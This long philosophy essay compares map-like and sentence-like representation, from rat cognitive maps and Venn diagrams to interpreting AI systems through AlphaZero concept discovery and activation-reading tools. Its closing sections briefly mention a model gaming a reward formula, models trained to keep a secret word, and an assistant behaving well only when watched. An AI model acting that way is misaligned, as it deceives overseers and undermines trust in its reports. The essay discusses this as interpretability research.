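A mouse that finds a detour must have some grasp of how places are arranged. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) recounts that Edward Tolman's rats learned shortcuts through mazes, which is hard to explain if they had only learned what to do at each place along a familiar route. Rats that explored a maze while fully fed, with no reward to look for, also learned their way through it. Tolman concluded in 1948 that a rat has a "cognitive map" of its surroundings. In the 1970s neuroscientists found place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Each of these cells fires mainly when the animal is at a particular location. They later found grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced locations, and cells that respond to head direction or distance from a border.

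Camp (2007) asks in *Thinking with Maps* whether thought could take place in maps. Many philosophers assume that thought must be like language, often on Fodor's grounds that thoughts have parts that recombine. Camp accepts that thoughts have such parts but denies that this makes them linguistic, because maps also have separate parts and rules for combining them. These rules work by position. Drawing a church above a river represents the church as north of the river, without a further symbol for "north of".

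### Three people and three seats

A seating chart is one of the simplest maps. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal sit in that order in a row of three seats, and three name cards are laid out to match. A language for the same scene needs nine atomic sentences, one for each pairing of a person with a seat, such as A1 for "Ann is in seat 1". The chart determines the truth values of all nine at once, making three true and six false. Swapping the cards for Ann and Ben changes four of these values.

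| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | true, then false | false, then true | false |
| Ben | false, then true | true, then false | false |
| Cal | false | false | true |

Someone who kept the same information as nine sentences would have to make the four changes separately, and changing only A2 to true would put Ann in two seats and two people in seat 2. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to mark the nine sentences as true or false, and only six of them describe possible seatings. The language allows the other 506, but no arrangement of three cards on three seats, one to a seat, represents any of them.

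The chart also shows some conclusions that nobody recorded separately. Ben starts out between the other two, and after the swap Ann is in the middle, next to Cal. Writers on diagrams call this a free ride. In a language, reaching the same conclusion takes an inference, with extra premises about which seats are next to each other.

But the chart is bad at representing partial knowledge. Suppose somebody knows only that Ann is in seat 1 or seat 2. In the language, A1 ∨ A2 expresses exactly that. On the chart, putting Ann's card on seat 1 would rule out seat 2, and leaving it off would omit the fact that she is in one of those two seats.

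The six seatings form 2⁶ = 64 sets, so the algebra has 64 propositions. If an empty seat means "not known", a single chart can express 16 of them. A full chart expresses one of the six propositions that contain a single seating. A chart with one card expresses one of nine propositions that contain two seatings, and a blank chart expresses the proposition that contains all six. A chart with two cards expresses the same proposition as a full chart, because it settles where the third person is. "Ann is in seat 1 or seat 2" contains four seatings, so it is one of the 48 propositions that no single chart can express.

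A new convention would let the chart show alternatives. Camp suggests marking them with stripes or flashing lights, so a striped card for Ann on each of two seats could mean that she is in one of them. This soon gets awkward, because adding that Ben is in seat 2 or Cal is in seat 3 would require another colour of stripe to show which alternatives go together.

Maps are also bad at representing general claims. One of Camp's examples is the claim that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun. A map can represent this only by putting such a person somewhere, at least in relation to other things. It also has no direct way of representing that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun.

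### Position instead of predication

Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, traces these strengths and weaknesses to the way maps combine their parts. Camp finds that theories of structured propositions mostly agree on four features of the operation that builds a proposition. It takes only one or two separate items at a time. It is very general, since almost any property can be ascribed to almost anything. It treats its inputs differently, which is why "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob". And it can apply to its own results, so clauses can be nested inside clauses without limit.

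Maps have little of this. Putting a marker on a map always makes the same kind of claim, that a certain thing is in a certain place. Camp compares maps to family trees, which branch much as the grammar of a sentence does but can represent only descent. It is simpler to suppose that maps and family trees each have their own way of combining parts, which limits what they can represent, than to insist that both are really made of predicates whose full range their users never use.

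Maps sometimes have layers. On a map of disease, colour might stand for the most common disease in each region, depth of colour for how common it is, and texture for how reliable the figures are. The texture then gives information about what the other two show. Camp attributes this layering to what the texture stands for, not to the order in which the mapmaker combined the marks, because a measure of reliability has to be about something.

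Camp's main argument is that changing a map differs from changing a set of sentences. Earlier philosophers had worked out exact truth conditions for simple maps by treating a map as a conjunction of small claims, such as that the post office is at one grid reference and the park at another. On that treatment, a reader has to infer that the post office is nearer to the park than to the grocery. If somebody corrects the post office's position but forgets to correct a sentence about what it is near, the sentences contradict each other, though each is still well formed. Moving the post office on a paper map changes its distance from everything else at the same time, so nobody could draw a map in which only some of those distances had changed.

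This difference is real on paper but harder to locate inside a machine. A computer might store only a list of grid references and calculate distances when it needs them, so, like a map, it would never have an outdated distance. Camp allows that a map in a computer or a brain need not be laid out in space, as long as operations on its parts automatically produce the matching changes in the layout it represents. By that standard, the list and the routine that calculates from it may well count together as a map. If so, we can't identify a map by examining the stored symbols alone.

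*Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* similarly warns that it is risky to model inner formats on public sentences, pictures and maps. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose distinguishing formats by their computational profiles instead of by our intuitions about words and maps. This seems the right approach to a system that nobody designed to be read. The chart suggests that a researcher can ask which changes a system makes together and which conclusions take it extra work.

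### Blumson's reply

Camp's argument threatens Fodor because it offers a different explanation of systematic thought. Anyone who can understand a map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy can also understand one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood. Ben Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, accepts this point about maps but denies that the explanation is different. Maps fit Fodor's own description of a language of thought, since they have other maps as parts and the same part can appear in many places. The map of Sydney is part of the map of New South Wales and part of the map of Australia, and a mapmaker could mistakenly put it in Africa.

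Blumson argues that maps also have rules that can be applied repeatedly to their own results. Suppose the innermost circle on a contour map represents a height of 100 metres, and each other circle represents a height 10 metres lower than the one inside it. These two rules give the next three circles heights of 90, 80 and 70 metres, and they work for any number of circles. Similarly, two rules give the meaning of "the father of the father of Annette", however long the phrase gets.

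A common objection is that a map has no smallest meaningful pieces for such rules to start from. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson pointed out that we could cut a map into pieces in many ways, none with a better claim than the others to give the basic units. Blumson answers that the rules can start from medium-sized parts, such as contour lines, and that the correct rules are the ones that match the abilities of people who read maps. He takes this idea from Gareth Evans, who applied it to language. Ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. A speaker might know a hundred separate meanings, or only twenty, one for each word. If the speaker forgot one name and could no longer understand the ten sentences containing it, that would be evidence that the speaker knew twenty. Researchers can also use this test on systems without words, by finding out which of an animal's or a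 network's abilities disappear together.

Blumson concedes that rules of this kind don't explain everything about maps. Two icons can be any distance apart, so endlessly many maps are possible without reapplying any rule. He also agrees that maps, unlike sentences, resemble what they represent. He thinks this resemblance explains why people adopt maps but has no bearing on whether maps and sentences share the same sort of structure.

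That reply seems too quick for the seating chart. The chart represents seats by places where a card can lie, so it can't put Ann in two seats, and the resemblance therefore limits what its user can represent. Blumson admits that maps have limits like this, but expects any resemblance between thoughts and things to be too abstract to restrict what anyone can think. He may be right about people, who can switch to sentences, but we would need experiments to find out whether he is right about rats.

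The disagreement is partly about what a representation needs in order to count as language-like. Maps qualify if it only needs parts that can be recombined, but most don't if it also needs predicates with arguments and symbols for "not" and "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues include these further features in their list.

### What a blank space means

Whether maps contain predicates depends partly on how we read their empty regions. The philosophers Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi (1999) treated regions of a map as names and colours as predicates, so that painting a region blue is like writing Water(a). On their theory, a map's blue is accurate only if every blue region stands for water and every other region stands for a place without water.

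Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, argues that the requirement about the other regions undermines the comparison. If a map marks mountains in grey, it represents any place without grey as having no mountains. Rescorla calls this the Absence Intuition. Predicates don't work this way, since "Portugal is mountainous" leaves open whether Spain is mountainous too. Rescorla concludes that putting a marker on a map differs from attaching a predicate to a name.

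Blumson thinks the missing grey only suggests that there are no mountains, because a helpful mapmaker would have used grey if there had been any. Similarly, if a friend helping someone choose between Spain and Portugal says only that Portugal is too mountainous, the friend suggests that Spain isn't. Rescorla had anticipated this reply by imagining that someone cuts all the non-grey parts out of the map. On Blumson's theory, the remaining pieces have the same truth conditions as the whole map, yet they no longer suggest anything about the gaps. Blumson answers that the pieces no longer represent those places, so nobody expects them to show what is there.

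Camp partly agrees with Blumson. The intuition that leaving something off a map means it isn't there is strong for published maps and weak for sketches. If someone sketches the way from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station at an important turning, nobody concludes that there are no other petrol stations on the way.

Appealing to helpful mapmakers works well for maps that people draw for each other, but nobody drew the rat's map, so we have to ask whether the rat treats an unmarked stretch as clear ground or as unexplored. If it runs straight across without slowing, an observer has some reason to write "there is no wall here". If it slows down and sniffs, the observer should write neither that formula nor its negation. This problem doesn't arise for the seating chart, because its six negative facts follow from the rule that each person takes one seat and each seat holds one person.

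Aguilera (2016), in *Cartographic Systems and Non-Linguistic Inference*, argues that some systems of maps can support reasoning without language and make it rational to infer one content from another. The seating chart shows how this could work. Suppose one chart has only Ann's card, on seat 1, and another has only Ben's, on seat 2. Laying one over the other leaves only seat 3 for Cal. Aguilera accepts that maps and sentences differ in important ways.

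A bolder position is that maps contain predicates. Its defenders point out that many symbols on a map are as arbitrary as words, and that a symbol and its position play different roles. People also combine maps with sentences when they reason. Someone with a street map and a note saying that the party is opposite the church can work out where to go. This shows that maps and sentences can share information, but not that they have the same structure, since people also combine sentences with photographs.

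### Content without concepts

Philosophers say that a state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world without using concepts. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck distinguishes two claims that go by this name. The weaker claim, the state view, is that someone can be in the state without having the concepts needed to describe its content. For example, a person can see an exact shade of blue without having a concept of that shade. On this view, the state could still have the same kind of content as a belief. The stronger claim, the content view, is that its content is of a different kind from a belief's. Heck defends the content view and uses cognitive maps as the clearest case.

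For Heck, having a concept means having a separate ability that helps explain many different thoughts. A person who thinks that a laptop is grey and that a car is grey uses the same ability both times. Heck doesn't think a cognitive map breaks up into such abilities. To write the content of a cognitive map of Boston as a structured proposition, we would have to join an enormous number of claims in some order. The map has no such order, and nothing its owner does depends on the order we choose, so the structure would explain nothing.

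Heck adds that if maps had propositions as their contents, we should expect maps for related propositions too, but often there are none. No map is the negation of someone's map of Boston or the disjunction of two people's maps. The objection also applies to sets of situations. For example, nobody has the same seat in the seatings Ann–Ben–Cal and Ben–Cal–Ann, so no chart, even one with empty seats, represents just those two possibilities.

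Heck proposes that the content of a map is a spatial distribution, an arrangement of things in space. This makes it easy to describe learning. When someone who expected a café on a corner finds a bank there, the new arrangement differs from the old one only at that corner. If we describe the change using sets of situations, an entirely different set replaces the old one, and we have to examine the details of the situations to see how little has changed.

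Heck thinks that seeing is similar. The sky and the sea each look a very particular shade, and Heck suspects that the viewer sees they are both blue only when classifying them. Someone looking at six coasters on a table may have to count them to know how many there are. Heck presents these claims as empirical conjectures. Pictures may also be less like sentences than maps are. Camp notes that a small change to a picture can make a great difference in one spot and almost none in another, so it isn't obvious that anyone could state exact rules for what pictures represent.

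In *Mapping content*, Schwartz and Fresco (2025) defend a similar conclusion about the cognitive maps of mammals. These maps give an animal information about its own location and the locations of landmarks in places it knows. Schwartz and Fresco argue that the maps are probably nonconceptual, and that we shouldn't understand them on the model of beliefs and desires. Their two arguments draw on empirical work, and both rely on an apparent difference in structure between cognitive maps and conceptual states.

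The evidence on place cells fits this view fairly well. As a rat runs through a maze, different cells fire at the start, at the first fork and at the second fork, and the pattern repeats after the run. This account doesn't require that a symbol for the rat be combined with a symbol for the second fork, but the rat's brain may still combine such symbols, since two systems with different formats could produce the same firing in these cells.

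It is also unclear how map-like the system is. Some researchers describe a patchwork of fragments at different scales. Others describe a network of places joined by paths, more like an underground railway diagram than a street map. We could write such a network as a list of formulas, one for each connection, and lose less than if we wrote a layout of distances and angles that way. Evidence for networks would therefore somewhat weaken the case for a special format.

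Even if Schwartz and Fresco are right, rats may still have beliefs. A cognitive map represents the surroundings as being a certain way, can be wrong, and guides where the animal goes. Anyone who denies that it is a belief because beliefs must be composed of concepts would have to say the same of the mental map that Stalnaker's Angus may have used.

### Diagrams with proofs

Logicians have shown that pictures can be formal, just as sentences can. In *The Logical Status of Diagrams* (1994), Sun-Joo Shin turned Venn diagrams, the overlapping circles often taught in school, into exact formal systems. In one of them, Venn-I, each circle stands for a set. Shading a region means that it is empty, and an X means that it contains something. A line joining Xs in different regions means that at least one of those regions contains something. Rules determine which drawings are well formed, when a diagram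 is true, and how someone may change it in a proof.

Suppose we know that all cats are hunters and that some pets are cats. We draw three overlapping circles, for cats, hunters and pets, and continue as follows:

1. Shade the part of the cats circle that is outside the hunters circle, because no cat fails to be a hunter.
2. Put an X in each of the two regions where a pet cat could be, one inside the hunters circle and one outside it, and join them with a line.
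3. Erase the X outside the hunters circle, because that region is shaded.
4. Read off the result. The remaining X is inside both the pets circle and the hunters circle, so some pets are hunters.

Erasing the X is the same kind of reasoning by exclusion that psychologists test with cups. Shin proved that the rules are sound, meaning they never lead from true diagrams to a false one. They are also complete, meaning they can reach every diagram that follows from the starting diagrams. Another of Shin's systems, Venn-II, also uses lines between whole diagrams to mean "or". It can express everything that logic can express with one-place predicates such as "is a cat", but it cannot express two-place predicates such as "chases".

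The American philosopher Charles Peirce had invented a more general system of graphs in the 1890s. Writing two claims side by side asserts both, and drawing a closed curve around a claim denies it. Blumson points out that these two devices are enough to define every combination of "not", "and" and "or". To represent with seating charts that Ann is in seat 1 or seat 2, we could put two charts side by side, one with only Ann's card, on seat 1, and the other with only her card, on seat 2. We would then draw a curve around each chart and a larger curve around both. The result means ¬(¬A1 ∧ ¬A2), which is true in the same situations as A1 ∨ A2.

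Blumson infers that ordinary maps lack "not" and "or" only by accident. But the curves get their meaning from convention and don't resemble anything in the room. They also take away the chart's main advantage, because neither small chart now shows where Ann is, and nobody can tell from the whole drawing who is next to whom.

Still, Shin's and Peirce's systems are formal languages. An observer who wants to write down what a rat believes could choose a formal language whose formulas are maps.

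### Whether formulas can still describe a map

If an animal's cognitive map combines its parts by arrangement, the structure reading is false of it, at least for formulas of the usual kind. Someone who wrote A1 ∧ B2 ∧ C3 for the seating chart would be claiming that the chart has a part that joins three separate sentences, and it doesn't. Blumson could defend a weaker version, on which a belief only needs parts that recombine. A map would satisfy that version, so being built like a formula would no longer distinguish sentences from maps.

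This argument does not refute the description reading. Camp grants that maps rule out possibilities, and that an extremely long sentence could capture the information in a map or even a picture, if necessary by listing the colour of every pixel. Heck grants that a spatial distribution determines a set of possible situations. We can therefore write A1 ∧ B2 ∧ C3 for the chart, as long as we mean only that the chart is accurate in exactly the situations where the formula is true.

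Heck's point about missing maps is more of a challenge, since the algebra contains propositions such as A1 ∨ A2 that no single chart can express. But a system may have more than one map. Rescorla, as Blumson reports, describes robots that assign probabilities to whole maps and adjust them as evidence comes in. Suppose a robot gives each of the six seatings a credence of 1/6. Its credence that Ann is in seat 1 or seat 2 is then 4/6, or about 0.67. If it sees that the person in seat 3 isn't Ann, two seatings drop out and that credence rises to 1. The robot now believes A1 ∨ A2 without an "or" in any of its charts, much as the parrot could have solved its task with mental pictures. Credences over charts can cover all 64 propositions in this way. (Blumson rightly adds that the probabilities are doing this work, and that they could just as well attach to sentences.)

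The description reading can credit a system with knowledge that the system can't readily use. There are six coasters in every situation that matches what the person at the table sees, so a description in terms of situations includes the belief that there are six, even if the person hasn't counted. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, and here the format helps to explain it. If we know that a rat uses something like a map, we can predict that it will be quick to find a new direct route and slow to use the information that food is in one of two places. We couldn't predict either from a list of the situations the rat has ruled out.

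Some maps also can't be described well by a set of situations. Heck suggests that a cognitive map might record only where each thing lies relative to its near neighbours. Suppose an animal's map has a bush 10 metres east of a well, a tree 10 metres south of the bush, a rock 10 metres west of the tree, and the well 15 metres north of the rock. Each of these could be true, but they can't all be true on flat ground, because the first three put the well 10 metres north of the rock. The set of situations that fit the map is therefore empty, as it is for any other contradiction. Four formulas, one for each pair of neighbours, describe the map much better, provided we don't also ascribe everything that follows from them.

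## Can every inner state be translated into sentences, and in only one way?

An observer who describes an animal's map by writing "the bush is 10 metres east of the well" has probably rounded. The map might put the bush at 10.03 metres, or at any distance nearby, and no language has a separate sentence for every distance. Any algebra of propositions has a formal description, but that description may need infinitely many atoms, each of which is only a label. So the existence of a formal description doesn't settle whether sentences that somebody could write can capture every inner state, or whether only one set of sentences would be correct.

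### More positions than sentences

Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can put all the sentences of a language in one numbered list, with the shortest first and sentences of equal length in alphabetical order. A collection is countable if all of it can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the positions on a line one metre long are not countable. Given any numbered list of positions written as decimals, we can build a position that isn't on it by making its first digit differ from the first digit of the first entry, its second digit from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. Most positions therefore have no sentence of their own.

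A language can still describe a system that represents position exactly, because a large set of sentences can together determine what no single sentence can. Let x be a ball's distance in metres from the left end of a one-metre track, and suppose the language has a sentence "x is at most q" for every fraction q. There are only countably many of these sentences, because each fraction can be written as a pair of whole numbers.

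Now take any position r, including one that has no name. The ball is at most r metres along exactly when it is at most q metres along for every fraction q above r. (If it were further along than r, some fraction would lie between r and the ball, and the sentence for that fraction would be false.) So an agent's credences in the sentences about fractions determine its credence about r:

credence in (x ≤ r) = the limit of its credences in (x ≤ q) as q comes down to r.

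For example, an agent that thinks every position equally likely has credence 0.71 in "x is at most 0.71", 0.708 in "x is at most 0.708" and 0.7072 in "x is at most 0.7072". Let r be the square root of one half, which is not equal to any fraction. As the fractions get closer to r from above, these credences approach 0.70710…, which is the agent's credence that x is at most r. The credence that the ball is between two positions is the difference between the credences that x is at most each position. The credences in intervals then determine the credence in every region that we can build from intervals with "not", "and" and "or", even in infinitely many steps. Two agents with the same credences in the sentences about fractions therefore have the same probability distribution over x.

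The argument assumes that credences add up across infinitely many exclusive alternatives, as well as two. Most probability theorists accept this, but Bruno de Finetti, a founder of Bayesianism, did not.

The difficulty doesn't arise in an artificial network, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. Each activation that Feng and colleagues studied consists of 5,120 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, a string of 81,920 zeros and ones identifies the activation completely. The string would fill about 27 pages, and a reader would learn nothing from it about what the network represents.

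### Length and vocabulary

Being expressible in principle is thus a weak requirement, and a useful description must also be short enough to read. If we need the ball's position only to the nearest centimetre, a hundred credences are enough for one ball, but ten balls whose positions may depend on each other in any way need 10²⁰. If the agent treats the balls as independent and its credences about each follow a bell curve, twenty numbers are enough, a mean and a spread for each ball. Whether a short description exists depends on how orderly the agent's credences are.

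A description may also need concepts that people don't have yet. A simple state can look complicated when it is described in the wrong terms. This happened with a network trained on the board game Othello, because the network records discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. English already had the right words in that case, but it may not have them in a case from chess.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

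AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had not been trained on human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of another network of grandmaster strength encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

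Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they wrote as a list of numbers v. To score an activation, they multiplied it by v number by number and added up the results. They then looked for a v that gave higher scores along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, using as few non-zero numbers as possible. (If a plan worked by avoiding something, they looked for lower scores.)

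This method gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two stages. First, they tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They chose an earlier version that rarely made the same move as the final one in positions fitting a given v, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they compared how well they could reconstruct each remaining v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept only those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

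Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

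| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score for the thirteen concepts rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Four players are too few to support a strong conclusion. None of them studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of their improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. This is better evidence that the directions correspond to something specific.

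In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn had advanced to attack it. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's shelter, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. English can describe all this, but it is much harder to state what this position has in common with the others that fit the same v. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description also fits a lot of ordinary chess, and they accept that it may not capture the whole concept.

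A formal language can express the concept even if we have no ready sentence for it. We could introduce a predicate V, count V(p) as true when the plan in position p passes the test for v, and use it in formulas like any other predicate. A chess player would need examples to understand the new symbol, much as a child needs examples to learn the word "red". The grandmasters saw examples without being given the symbol, and seem to have learned at least part of the concept. We can't tell from their scores whether any of them now groups positions exactly as AlphaZero does.

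### Interpreting Karl

Even when a language has enough sentences, an observer must choose the right ones. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, considers an interpreter who at first knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. Suppose the speaker says "tam" whenever it rains, and once when a neighbour's sprinkler wets the window. Perhaps "tam" means rain and the speaker made a mistake, or perhaps it means falling water and the speaker was right. The interpreter can't work out the belief or the meaning without the other, so must settle both together. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation. To get started, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. This assumption is called the principle of charity.

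Davidson's interpreter relies on behaviour, while the interpreter in Lewis's problem about Karl also has the physical facts about Karl's brain. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, proposed a standard format for recording the results. Each entry states whether Karl believes or desires something, how strongly and when, and identifies the proposition by a sentence, together with the language and context in which the sentence expresses it. An entry for the animal with two cups could look like this:

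Just after seeing the empty right cup, the animal believes to degree 0.67 the proposition that the English sentence "there is food under the left cup" expresses in this conversation.

The sentence identifies the proposition and need not occur inside the animal, so the format requires only the description reading. Recording the context also removes some of the noise in the mapping. For example, "Half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" could appear in two entries with different contexts and different credences.

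In a later postscript, Lewis (1983) thought he had focused too much on Karl as an individual, because Karl belongs to a kind of creature. It is less clear which other systems belong to the same kind as an artificial network.

More than one interpretation may fit the evidence. If an animal takes the left cup, it may believe that the food is on the left and want food, or believe that the food is on the right and want to avoid it. As long as we reverse both the beliefs and the desires consistently, the two interpretations predict the same choices. The principle of charity rules out the second if the animal watched the food go under the left cup, since that interpretation makes the animal wrong about something it had just seen.

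The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that rival translations of a language would remain whatever the evidence, a view known as the indeterminacy of translation. In his best-known example, a speaker of a foreign language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* takes Quine's argument to mean that there can never be a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

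This example is less troubling if a proposition is a set of possible situations. A rabbit is present in exactly the situations where undetached rabbit parts are present, so both translations ascribe the same belief. The choice between them matters for the structure reading, which requires a belief to have definite parts. Other rival translations do ascribe different beliefs. In Jeffrey's decision theory, for example, two different sets of credences and utilities can fit the same preferences. The agent's choices can't determine which set is correct, though facts about its brain might.

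### Seven coins in a ring

Somebody might hope to avoid these problems by finding a part of the world with the same structure as the system's internal states. For example, if seven of a network's activations form a ring, they might represent the days of the week, which also form a ring, with Monday following Sunday.

The mathematician Max Newman explained in 1928 why structure alone can't establish this, in an objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If this means only that *some* relation connects things in a certain pattern, the same is true of any collection with enough members, because a relation, as logicians define it, is just a set of pairs. Seven coins in a drawer also form a ring if we list them in any order and pair each coin with the next one and the last with the first. There are 5,040 ways to match seven activations with seven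 coins, and for each of them we can define a relation that pairs two coins exactly when the matching activations are paired.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties and relations are better candidates than others for what words refer to. Some are natural, meaning that the things that share them really resemble each other. Others, like the relation between the coins, are arbitrary lists. Lewis holds that words refer to more natural things where possible, and cites an earlier paper on the same problem about thought. On his view, the best interpretation of Karl fits Karl's behaviour and ascribes reasonably natural contents to him.

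Preferring natural contents is a plausible way to exclude the coins, but it could mislead someone interpreting an unfamiliar system. The positions that fit one of AlphaZero's directions may have no short definition in terms Lewis would count as natural. An observer with this preference might then write "White is improving the placement of the pieces", which would oversimplify what those positions have in common.

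A state's causes and effects are more useful for working out what it represents. Chalmers identifies two principles behind many theories of content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents what the system uses the state to deal with. If the network moves from one activation to the next at midnight, and altering the activation makes it print the wrong day, then the activations aren't about coins in a drawer. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that the use principle often leaves more than one candidate for what a state represents.

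### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes to turn Lewis's problem into an engineering project, which he calls thought logging. A thought logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges with credence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. A log could instead include only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. A better version would also show which attitudes were reasons for others.

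Lewis's format uses only sentences from our language or Karl's. Chalmers also allows for propositions that neither language can express. He says that logging them may require new notation, and that even this might capture them imperfectly. A predicate like V would be an example of such notation.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that indeterminacy threatens this project. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to recover. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that the best rational interpretation fixes what a system believes.

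The argument is right that a log can't be more definite than the facts it records, but a less definite log could still be useful. If nothing could decide between Jeffrey's two sets of credences, for example, the log could give 0.5 for the middling outcome, where both sets agree, and a range of 0.125 to 0.25 for the bad one.

Disagreement about whether a system is trustworthy would be more serious, and trustworthiness is a reason given in the abstract for wanting such interpretations. An AI assistant might behave well because it wants to help, or because it believes that someone is watching. These explanations predict different behaviour when nobody is watching, so more evidence could decide between them, and this is not a case of indeterminacy. Showing that logs are unreliable on this point would require two interpretations that disagree about trustworthiness but fit all possible evidence.

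### Networks that describe activations

Researchers have begun to build partial thought logs for language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer English questions about activations inserted alongside the question. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained on activations from such secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

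A question may also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't ask one. It uses two models made from copies of the language model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers score the result as

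1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction of an activation from text scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8 with texts of up to about 500 word-pieces. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. A page of English can therefore preserve much of one activation, and many different pages would preserve about as much.

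The texts contain many errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a text naming a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but a false claim about the model's own reasoning is harder to detect. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that claims about the passage were more likely to be true if they described its general theme or recurred in the texts for neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to reliably test individual claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the method on hidden facts with known answers, such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language.

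A stronger check is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the text to make it about a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

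In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps to explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier experiment tested the role of a model's internal feature for Texas directly. Researchers replaced it with the feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld add that the deletion test covered only claims about the passage, not about the model's thinking.

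Šekrst and Geld also think that the results of editing a text can be interpreted in several ways. In another experiment, a model asked for an odd number gave even ones when its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text made the model give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could instead be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output, since the edit would have the same effect in either case. Further experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities, for example by checking whether the edit also changes what the model does in a different task with the same reward.

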